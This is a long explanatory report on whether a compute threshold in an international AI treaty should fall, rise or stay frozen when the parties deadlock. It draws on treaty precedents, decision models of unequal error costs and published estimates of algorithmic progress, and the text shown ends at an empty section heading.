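# Whether a deadlocked AI compute threshold should drift tighter or looser

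## What a compute threshold is and how it drifts when treaty parties cannot agree

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which training an artificial intelligence (AI) model is subject to a special rule. Developers train the most capable models by running vast numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more operations can generally do more. European Union law already includes such a threshold, and several drafts of an international treaty on advanced AI depend on one. Training methods and chips keep improving, so a number that suits one year may not suit the next, and the drafts allow it to be revised. If the states in the treaty cannot agree on a new number, a default rule determines whether the old one falls, rises or stays the same. A threshold that is too high lets dangerous training escape oversight, while one that is too low burdens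 many harmless developers, gives inspectors more than they can check and tempts states to stop complying.

### What the number measures

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Even at full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week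 to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about which operations to count. A model learns to predict text in *pre-training*, then goes through *post-training*, which is chiefly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because they found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and because counting it would mean updating the total each time another company fine-tuned the model. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and heavier reinforcement learning can push post-training's share above it. The EU's AI Act counts both stages.

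Compute has several properties that are useful to rule-makers. Developers can estimate it before a training run from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so because millions of dollars are at stake. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model. Cost also rises with compute. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect students and small firms.

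Compute is more loosely linked to risk. More compute correlates with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the model. They also discuss the critic Sara Hooker, who doubts that compute tracks risk well and expects thresholds to go out of date quickly.

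A treaty could avoid much of the updating problem by limiting capability instead of compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer can make a finished model do badly on a test. Heim and Koessler also considered *effective compute*, which corrects the FLOP count for better algorithms. They advised regulators against it because researchers have not agreed on which performance score to use for the correction. The remaining option is raw FLOP, although limits set in raw FLOP tend to become outdated.

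### Reporting, monitoring and ban thresholds

The burden on a developer whose training run exceeds the threshold depends on what the rule requires. Under a *reporting threshold*, the developer tells an authority about the run and hands over some results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer whose run exceeds such a threshold but poses no danger loses some staff time.

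A *monitoring threshold* is far more intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that sets one at 10^22 FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. Above the threshold, a developer must submit all training code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site must each approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft places no requirements on runs below 10^22 FLOP.

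A *ban threshold* prohibits all runs above it. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, chose the same figure, and his draft also requires regulation of everything from 10^21 FLOP upwards. Some plans add a step between regulation and prohibition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

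Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The two draft treaties do the opposite, banning training at a hundredth of the compute at which the American order required only a report. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Lowering a reporting threshold tenfold means more reports, whereas lowering a ban threshold by the same factor shuts down projects that were legal the year before. A treaty with several thresholds could therefore give each its own default.

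### How parties revise a number, and what deadlock leaves behind

Treaties usually keep technical figures in an annex, an attachment that the member states can change without renegotiating the main text. They make these changes at a regular meeting called the *conference of the parties*. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting. The parties seek consensus but, if every effort to reach it fails, may adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision then binds every party and normally takes effect six months after it is circulated.

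Other treaties let a state stay out of a change that the rest adopt. The Stockholm Convention restricts long-lived toxic chemicals, and its conference often changes the annexes. The UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) lists changes from every conference between the fourth and the tenth. Yet twenty states, including China, India and Russia, have declared that a change binds them only once they ratify it, according to *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention*. An AI treaty with the same rule could leave China at the old threshold while other parties moved to the new one.

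Deadlock means that some parties want a new threshold but no proposal gets the support the treaty requires. How easily this happens depends on the voting rule. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of a council that must act by consensus, so one objection can block a new threshold.

Some default always applies, because a company planning a training run for next month needs to know the limit whether or not the conference agreed on one. If the treaty has no clause for deadlock, the last agreed number continues to bind. Miotti's draft seems to work this way. Its article on revisions provides for a conference at least once a year and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but it has no rule for a year in which the conference fails. Scher and colleagues explicitly state that the council does not adopt a change without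 consensus. They allow the head of the technical body to change a threshold immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the old number returns after thirty days unless the council approves the change.

### A falling, a rising or a frozen number

With *tighter drift*, the FLOP threshold falls on a schedule for as long as the deadlock lasts, so the rule covers smaller and smaller runs. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* included a one-step version of this. It required parties to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases from the 1986 level "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. If states that wanted to keep the weaker limit had failed to win that vote, the limit would have tightened without further agreement.

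With *looser drift*, the threshold rises on a schedule, so only larger runs stay covered. Heim and Koessler mention one way to write such a rule, which is to keep the threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. It would then rise for as long as the largest runs kept growing.

An expiry date is the extreme case of loosening, because the limit disappears when it lapses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the compute limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years or end it. If they could not agree on an extension either, there would be no limit.

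The remaining choice is a *frozen threshold*, which keeps its value until the parties agree on a new one. It looks cautious, and it is the default if the treaty's drafters don't specify how the threshold should change during a deadlock.

### Why a frozen threshold is not neutral

A frozen number stands still while two things around it move, and they pull its effect in opposite directions.

One is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that progress in algorithmic efficiency lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute. If the threshold is frozen, the best model a developer can train just below it therefore improves every year. Finke likewise argues that a treaty limit would not stop AI progress even if it were set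 below the amounts of compute in common use.

The other is *price-performance*, or how much compute a given sum buys. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford a run above the threshold. Heim and Koessler stress that this does not change the danger of a run at a given FLOP count. It does bring more developers under the rule and give inspectors more work.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year and price-performance by a factor *p*, then after *t* years a run at a frozen threshold *T* yields the capability that would have taken *T* × *a*^*t* FLOP at the start, and it costs 1/*p*^*t* as much. To keep the capability at the threshold constant, the parties would have to lower it to *T*/*a*^*t*. To keep the cost of reaching the threshold constant, they would have to raise it to *T* × *p*^*t*. No single threshold does both, and the ratio between the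 two grows by a factor of *a* × *p* every year. If developers also multiply their budgets by *b* each year, the threshold would have to rise even faster to cover the same share of developers, by a factor of *p* × *b* each year.

This illustration assumes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and three years of deadlock. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60 a year, and the illustration uses the lowest, 3. It sets *p* to 1.39, which corresponds to the doubling every 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler report for machine-learning chips, and starts from their price of $7 million.

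| Default | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compute that the same capability needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about $100,000 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Frozen | 10^25 FLOP | about $2.6 million | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Rises 1.39-fold a year | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

If capability stands in for risk, the frozen threshold has loosened by a factor of 27 in terms of risk. But it has tightened in terms of burden, because a run that reaches it now costs little more than a third of the original price. Growing budgets add to the tightening. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer whose runs initially used 1/64 of the threshold would reach it after three years.

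The falling threshold holds capability steady, but it also covers training runs that cost about as much as a skilled employee. Barnett accepts this consequence. He argues that once developers can train dangerous models below the limit, the limit has to come down, and inspectors also have to find and watch the smaller groups of chips that can now do such training. If algorithms keep improving, he expects compute controls to become infeasible at some point, for instance when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that the amount of compute under inspection must either grow over time or be large from the start.

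Heim and Koessler are less sure that the threshold should fall at all. They treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast it might need to fall. Society may learn to cope with models of a given strength, AI may help defenders more than attackers, or closer study may show that models above the threshold are harmless. Any of these would justify a slower fall, or a rise. They also see a dilemma in algorithmic progress, because lowering the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities brings start-ups and academics under it. A higher threshold would spare them, but regulators who raise it only because chips have become cheaper accept more risk.

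A fixed schedule for lowering the threshold can also fall behind, because algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A threshold that fell threefold a year would have taken nearly two years to catch up. Their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, to slow the drift. If those restrictions held, a frozen threshold would loosen much less, so the case for lowering it by default depends partly on what else is in the treaty.

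### What evidence there is

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with a compute threshold in an annex is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist, and Finke describes efforts towards any such agreement as at a very early stage. But governments have begun to ask for binding rules. In September, Singapore's foreign minister urged the United Nations to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of the most advanced models. Even on the narrower subject of AI-powered weapons, UN-backed negotiations in Geneva ended in November without firm rules and with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to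 the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

No one has yet observed a treaty's compute threshold drifting during a deadlock, so the evidence on which way it should move comes from theory, measurements of algorithms and hardware, and analogies with domestic laws and older treaties. The analogies need particular care because the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year. A tonne of a given ozone-destroying gas does the same damage every year, so a frozen limit on tonnes stays equally strict.

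## Theory: what unequal costs of error imply for the direction of drift

The theoretical case for either tightening or loosening the threshold starts from the harm each kind of error would do. The people who have drafted AI treaties think that letting a dangerous model through would be far worse than burdening a harmless one. That belief helps decide how low the threshold should start, but has much less bearing on which way the threshold should move afterwards.

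### What the drafters and their critics hold

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which are 10^24 FLOP for a ban and 10^22 for monitoring. Its goal is for the world to have the most advanced models it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that too low a limit would waste a great deal of value. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research unaided. Companies predict how well a large model will perform using *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to small training runs. These curves predict a statistical error score, which someone would still have to connect to real abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the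 same.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore set the ban's threshold a little below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, although it did not consider the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

Uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous is a good reason to start with a low threshold. It is a weaker reason to keep the threshold fixed, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, probably more. At that pace, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with a legal run of 10^24 FLOP after about fifteen months. Scher and colleagues rely on restrictions on algorithm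 research to prevent this fall. Their draft has no schedule for lowering the threshold if some of that research continues despite the restrictions while the United States and China disagree.

Heim and Koessler think it is not obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. One reason is that regulators cover today's largest models as a precaution, because they might be dangerous, without proof that they are. If a threshold is precautionary in this way, Heim and Koessler expect it to rise as researchers learn which models are harmless. They recommend that regulators review the number at least every couple of months and be able to override even a threshold that adjusts automatically. This advice assumes a regulator that is able to act, which a deadlocked treaty lacks.

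Miotti's draft treaty comes closest to proposing a falling threshold, but only in its summary, which states that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The article on revisions says only that both thresholds will be "updated", not in which direction. Another article would let a future agency adjust both thresholds, and lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. A state that ratified the treaty would therefore not have agreed to any particular reduction. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, states the stakes more clearly, with a higher chance of human extinction on one side and a delay to some safe AI development on the other.

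### A model of the two errors

Let *D* be the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous, and *T* the threshold. If *T* is above *D*, developers can train dangerous models without oversight. If *T* is below *D*, the rule covers harmless training runs between *T* and *D*. Suppose the cost of error is *m*, for missed danger, for each factor of ten by which *T* is too high, and *b*, for burden, for each factor of ten by which it is too low.

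Now raise *T* slightly. With probability P(*D* < *T*) the threshold was already too high, and the rise adds to the cost at rate *m*. Otherwise it was too low, and the rise saves cost at rate *b*. The best threshold is the point at which these effects cancel:

*m* × P(*D* < *T*) = *b* × (1 − P(*D* < *T*)), which gives P(*D* < *T*) = *b* / (*b* + *m*).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a burden, the parties should accept a 10% chance that danger starts below the threshold. By the same rule, a newspaper seller who loses more on an unsold copy than on a missed sale stocks fewer copies than the number of customers on a typical day. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the rule for people who buy protection against an uncertain event, and traces it to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. Electricity grid operators use it to decide how much reserve power to hold.

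This example uses illustrative inputs, not estimates. Suppose the parties' best guess for *D* is 10^26 FLOP, with a bell-shaped uncertainty that has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and *m* = 9*b*. The best threshold is then about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the best guess. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for any capability threefold a year, *D* falls by a factor of 27 in three years, and the chance that *D* lies below a frozen threshold rises from 10% to about 56%. If they cut it sixfold a year, the chance rises to about 85%.

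The table compares three defaults after three years of deadlock. Each cell shows the chance that danger starts below the threshold, then the expected cost in multiples of *b*. The rising threshold grows 1.39-fold a year, in line with chip price-performance.

| Default | Algorithms stand still | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | 0.3%, cost 2.7 | 10%, cost 1.8 | 35%, cost 2.8 |
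| Frozen | 10%, cost 1.8 | 56%, cost 4.6 | 85%, cost 10.2 |
| Rises 1.39-fold a year | 20%, cost 1.9 | 72%, cost 7.0 | 93%, cost 13.6 |

The loss from the falling threshold never exceeds 2.8*b*, even when its schedule is wrong. The frozen threshold is better if algorithms don't improve and much worse if they do.

The starting level is sensitive to the inputs. Under the same beliefs about *D*, MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would be the best choice if a miss were about 43 times as bad as a burden. If the standard deviation were two orders of magnitude, a miss would need to be little more than five times as bad. MIRI argues from this wider uncertainty, emphasising how little anyone knows about *D*.

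Researchers also disagree about whether compute is a good measure of risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. In the model, a poor proxy means a wide spread of possible values for *D*. Doubling the standard deviation to two orders of magnitude lowers the best threshold to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP when *m* = 9*b*. It also doubles the expected cost of even the best threshold. The critics therefore have a good argument for finding a better measure, but it doesn't support a higher threshold as long as misses are worse than burdens.

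### Why the cost ratio sets the level and not the direction

If the two errors cost the same, the best threshold is the median of *D*, which falls from 10^26 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years of threefold annual progress. This is a drop by a factor of 27, the same as for *m* = 9*b*, and the factor is the same for any other cost ratio. It is also the same if passing the danger level by a little is as bad as passing it by a lot, provided the costs depend only on the ratio of *T* to *D*. Someone who worries mainly about burdening developers should start with a higher threshold, but has the same reason to lower it as *D* falls.

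Unequal costs matter again when the parties don't know whether *D* is falling. Suppose it will either fall threefold a year for three years or stay where it is, and the parties must write the default in advance. With *m* = 9*b*, wrongly freezing the threshold adds 2.9*b* to the expected cost, while wrongly lowering it adds about 1.0*b*. The falling default is better if the parties see at least a one-in-four chance that algorithms will keep improving, compared with one in two if the costs were equal. Few people in the field expect algorithms to stop improving without a ban on research, so the chance is well above both figures and the falling default is better in either case.

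Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a threshold, such as learning, correspond to changes in the model's inputs. If research halved the uncertainty about *D* without moving the best guess, the best threshold would rise by a factor of about 4.4. If research removed the uncertainty completely and confirmed the best guess, it would rise by a factor of 19. Threefold annual progress lowers the threshold by a factor of 27 over three years, so research would justify a net rise only if it showed that danger starts well above the level the parties had feared.

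Evidence of that kind can be hard to obtain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same logic of unequal costs of error to the decision to release a model. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and treats an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as a delay, it needs at least 915 test cases to rule out a harm rate of one in a hundred. That is feasible under current practice, but ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes 92,097 cases, which is not. A party that asks for a higher threshold because tests have found no danger would similarly need far more tests to rule out rarer harms.

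Rising burdens are another reason, since *b* may grow as more developers reach the threshold. But for the frozen threshold to be right after three years of threefold progress, *b* would have to rise from a ninth of *m* to about 1.3 times *m*. With sixfold progress, it would have to reach nearly six times *m*. Increases that large are hard to believe for any model that could cause a catastrophe, though they may be possible if a lower threshold endangers the treaty itself.

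Finally, society might adapt, so that it takes a stronger model to do the same harm. If adaptation outpaced algorithmic progress and *D* rose threefold a year, the rising threshold in the table would cost 2.3*b* after three years and the falling one 4.1*b*. A falling default would then be a mistake, but a smaller one than freezing the threshold while *D* falls just as fast. States that saw their defences improving could also agree to raise the threshold. A single state could still refuse, so under an automatic fall those who want to loosen have to persuade the others.

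### Damage that nobody can undo

The model assigns a loss to each error and assumes that the parties can then choose again, but some errors can't be reversed. MIRI warns that once someone has created a dangerous AI, it may be impossible to contain. Anyone with a copy of an AI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it even if the parties later tighten the threshold.

Economists studied this kind of decision in the 1970s, when they were considering dams and wilderness. The OECD credits Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) with *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, illustrate it with a two-period model in which a government can develop a piece of land now or later.

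The same arithmetic applies to a threshold. Suppose that allowing a class of larger models this year brings a benefit of 2. Next year the models bring another 10 if they are safe (a 90% chance) or a loss of 50 if they are dangerous (a 10% chance), for an expected benefit of 4. A government that expects to learn nothing during the year allows the models now, because that is worth 6 and waiting is worth 4. If research during the year will reveal whether the models are safe, waiting is worth 9, because the government gets the 10 in nine cases out of ten and keeps the models banned in the other. Waiting is then the better choice, and the quasi-option value is 5, the difference between 9 and 4.

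Fisher and Hanemann point out that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now but does not rule it out. In the example, the government should still go ahead if the first year's benefit were more than 5. They also point out that the result depends on the information arriving whether or not anyone develops the land. If a company can discover how much oil lies under the seabed only by drilling, the chance to learn is a reason to drill.

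Advanced AI is partly like the oil field. Researchers can study existing models, and MIRI's proposal would let people keep using models trained before the treaty. But some dangers may appear only in models that nobody has trained. This supports training a few such models under guard much more than it supports letting every developer train them. Miotti's plan in *Taking control* takes this approach, as it would allow research above the ban threshold only inside one secure multinational institution. Fisher and Hanemann make the corresponding point about land, where the value of early development depends on how much development is needed to learn from it.

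A stricter rule also causes damage that is hard to undo. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do lasting harm, which favours acting early. But a policy against pollution makes firms spend money they can't recover, such as on equipment to clean power station smoke, and this favours waiting until more is known. An AI ban has similar sunk costs, such as idle data centres, abandoned projects and dispersed research teams.

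Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often the larger of the two, and he counts political inflexibility as part of it. This matters a great deal for a default rule, because a treaty body that acts by consensus may be unable to raise a threshold that has fallen too far. One member can block the rise even if nearly all the parties regret the fall.

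The balance then depends on how bad each irreversible loss would be. The usual environmental cases involve damage that builds up over decades, while Sims revisits the result for a tipping point that policy can avoid. If a model could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, that loss would outweigh any quantity of idle chips. If the danger is serious but limited, the sunk costs of a ban could well be larger. Economists also disagree about how widely the case for flexibility applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most researchers had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

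### Precaution against which error?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that "better safe than sorry", which is how many people would summarise the case for a falling threshold, gives no guidance if taken literally, because there are risks on every side. Banning a new drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease, so the principle would rule out both allowing the drug and withholding it.

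The objection applies to compute thresholds. A low threshold could delay medical research, require intrusive inspection of ordinary computing, or push training into hidden facilities and states outside the treaty. Someone who feared these outcomes could invoke precaution to argue for a higher threshold. Calling a falling default "the cautious option" assumes that only a high threshold is dangerous.

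Sunstein himself gave a partial reply in later work, where he accepted a narrower principle for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, provided that governments also weigh the downsides of the precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that choosing the option with the least bad worst case makes sense under three conditions: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, at least one realistic outcome is unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they give up by playing safe. MIRI's fog meets the first condition, and extinction meets the second if it is a realistic outcome. It is much more doubtful that people care little about what they would give up, since MIRI concedes that a limit set too low would forgo a huge amount of value.

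The expected-cost model offers another answer to Sunstein's objection because it doesn't depend on a precautionary principle. It counts the harm from both errors, so the objection becomes a dispute about the sizes of *m* and *b*, which evidence can at least narrow. Pindyck draws a similar lesson from climate policy, where an unknown tipping point is a reason to intervene earlier and more strongly but doesn't determine how much more strongly. He asks, seriously, whether countries should return their greenhouse gas emissions to the level of 1930.

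Part of the objection still holds. The simple model leaves out the possibility that a threshold set too low will fail to prevent the catastrophe, because developers hide their training runs or states leave the treaty. The strict rule would then end in the same disaster as the lax one.

### When strictness costs compliance

Suppose a lower threshold covers 95% of dangerous runs, but only half of those runs comply, so it catches 47.5% of all dangerous runs. A higher threshold that covers 60% of dangerous runs, with 90% compliance, catches 54%. The lower threshold looks safer in the treaty text, but it lets more dangerous runs through.

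The share that a treaty catches is coverage multiplied by compliance, so tightening helps only if compliance falls by a smaller factor than coverage grows. In this example coverage grows by a factor of 1.58, so the stricter threshold catches more only if compliance stays above 57%. The returns also diminish. Moving from 95% to 99% coverage catches only about 4% more, which a fall in compliance from 50% to 48% would cancel.

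This reasoning is often used to argue against setting a very low threshold at the start. During a deadlock it works differently, because a frozen threshold loses coverage every year. In the illustrative model, the chance that the threshold covers the danger level starts at 90%. After three years of threefold progress, it is still 90% under the falling default but only 44% under the frozen one. If these chances are treated as coverage rates and compliance with the frozen threshold stays at 90%, the frozen threshold's effective coverage is 40%. The falling threshold does better as long as its compliance stays above 44%, about half that of the frozen one. With sixfold progress and a schedule that keeps pace, that minimum drops to 15%.

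Over three years, the break-even point is a loss of about 21% of the remaining compliance each year. The parties should keep tightening if each threefold cut drives away a tenth of those who still comply, but freeze if it drives away a third. We can't tell from theory which is more realistic, and experience with other treaties is a better guide than intuition.

The loss may grow as the threshold falls, because each cut brings in smaller organisations, which have less to gain from the treaty and fewer lawyers. Smaller runs are also harder to detect. MIRI admits that this favours a higher threshold, since a run of 10^26 FLOP is much more noticeable than one of 10^24, but it chose not to give this much weight. One commenter on MIRI's post would give it far more. The commenter thinks enforcement would be hopeless if a superintelligence turned out to need only 10^20 FLOP, or about a day's work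 for one high-end chip, and would prefer a plan that doesn't depend on enforcement. Another commenter expects resistance to the 10^24 ban simply because it is so far below the thresholds in existing European and Californian law.

Compliance may also fall in jumps, because a state that leaves the treaty removes all of its developers at once. If it is one of the two or three states with the most advanced laboratories, its departure may put most of the dangerous runs outside the treaty. The multiplication above treats compliance as if it were spread evenly, but losing China may remove nearly all of the treaty's benefit, whereas losing a thousand small firms would remove little of it if the United States and China stayed.

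A schedule that lowers the threshold should therefore have a floor, at the point where another cut would lose more through compliance than it gains in coverage. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, expect the threshold to reach such a point. They expect any verification regime short of a draconian one to last only a few years unless algorithm research is also limited. Below the floor, a lower threshold gives no extra protection, and the parties need some other kind of control.

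### A report and a ban call for different schedules

Both *m* and *b* depend on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold, and *b* is far larger for a ban than for a report, because a ban prevents the whole model and any benefits it would have brought. If, for illustration, the ratio of *m* to *b* is 99 for a reporting threshold and 3 for a ban, then with the same beliefs about *D* as before, the best reporting threshold is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the best ban threshold is about 2 × 10^25, about 45 times higher. These ratios are open to challenge, because a report only tells the authorities about a dangerous run whereas a ban stops it, so missing a run loses more protection under a ban. MIRI would presumably put the ratio for a ban far above 3.

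Compliance depends on strictness, so the reporting threshold and the ban threshold should fall at different rates. If it didn't, both should fall at the same rate as *D*. A company has little reason to defy a treaty just to avoid filing a report, so a reporting threshold can probably fall threefold a year for some time without losing a fifth of its compliance annually. The authority's ability to read the reports is more likely to limit how fast that threshold can fall. A falling ban shuts down projects, which gives the companies and governments running them strong reason to resist. A monitoring threshold as intrusive as the one Scher and colleagues propose would meet resistance closer to that against a ban than to that against a reporting requirement.

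Heim and Koessler reach a similar division from a different premise, that compute should serve only as a first filter. They say regulators could impose some restrictions as a precaution but should remove them if a model proves safe. Heim and Koessler make an exception for a threshold so high that it affects only a few well-funded companies. A ban whose threshold keeps falling would eventually no longer qualify for that exception.

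An exemption procedure makes a falling ban easier to defend because it lowers *b*. If a developer of medical software can get permission for a large run, the threshold can fall further before it does much harm. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body grant exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and each member of the governing council can veto them. If one hostile member can block all exemptions during a deadlock, the ban gets harsher just when the parties have lost the ability to correct it. If exemptions instead continue unless the council acts together to stop them, they can still limit the harm from a falling threshold.

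### Who gains by blocking agreement

The default also affects negotiations, because each party compares any proposal with what will happen if talks fail. Under tighter drift, a state that wants a low threshold can refuse every compromise and get what it wants by waiting, while states with large AI industries have to offer something to stop the fall. Looser drift gives the advantage to states with large industries, especially those with the most chips, because they can use the higher limit first. A frozen threshold favours states that want fewer limits on capability and have the best algorithms, because capability can still rise under it. Under the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could bring about the default alone. A falling threshold that hurts both would give them a reason to resume talks, but also a reason to leave the treaty. A state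 can credibly threaten to leave only if it would be better off outside, so drafters who choose tighter drift have to penalise withdrawal, for example by denying advanced chips to states that leave, or lower the threshold slowly enough that staying remains the better choice.

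## Measurements: how fast better algorithms loosen a fixed threshold

In theory, a falling default is better than a frozen one if algorithms keep improving, and how much better depends on how fast they improve. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things. Few measure how much more capable models trained with a fixed amount of compute become each year, which is what matters for a treaty.

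The usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method reaches the same test result with a third of the compute, the gain is 3. Better training data also counts because, like better algorithms, it lets a developer do more with the same chips.

### Trends in published models

The easiest way to estimate the gain is to use models that developers have already described. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from, with an added term for the passage of time. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, which later work usually rounds to three.

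A fit like this covers a long period, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had trained a 2012 design on a 2023 budget. Newer models were usually larger too, so the fit has to separate two trends that moved together. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any date. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, calls that assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, where he works. He adds that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate also leaves out post-training and stops in 2023.

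Test scores are closer than prediction error to what people mean by capability, but most tests stop being useful within a year or two, once every new model gets nearly full marks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other colleagues addressed this by putting 38 tests on one scale, giving each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number. A model should score 50% on a test when the two numbers are equal, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because many models had taken several of the tests, 1,324 scores were enough to place 179 models on the scale, including early and recent models that had no test in common.

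The next step was to relate capability to training compute:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To hold *C* constant, ln *F* therefore has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means compute falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

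Almost everything depends on *k*, and three families are weak evidence for its value. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, a difference the researchers could not explain. Across the families, the plausible range is 1 to 50. When the researchers tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to about nine.

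Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can finish, and estimated about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence behind it shoddy. His estimate is still the group's newest yearly rate, since Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, contains no later one.

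### Catching up with a known capability

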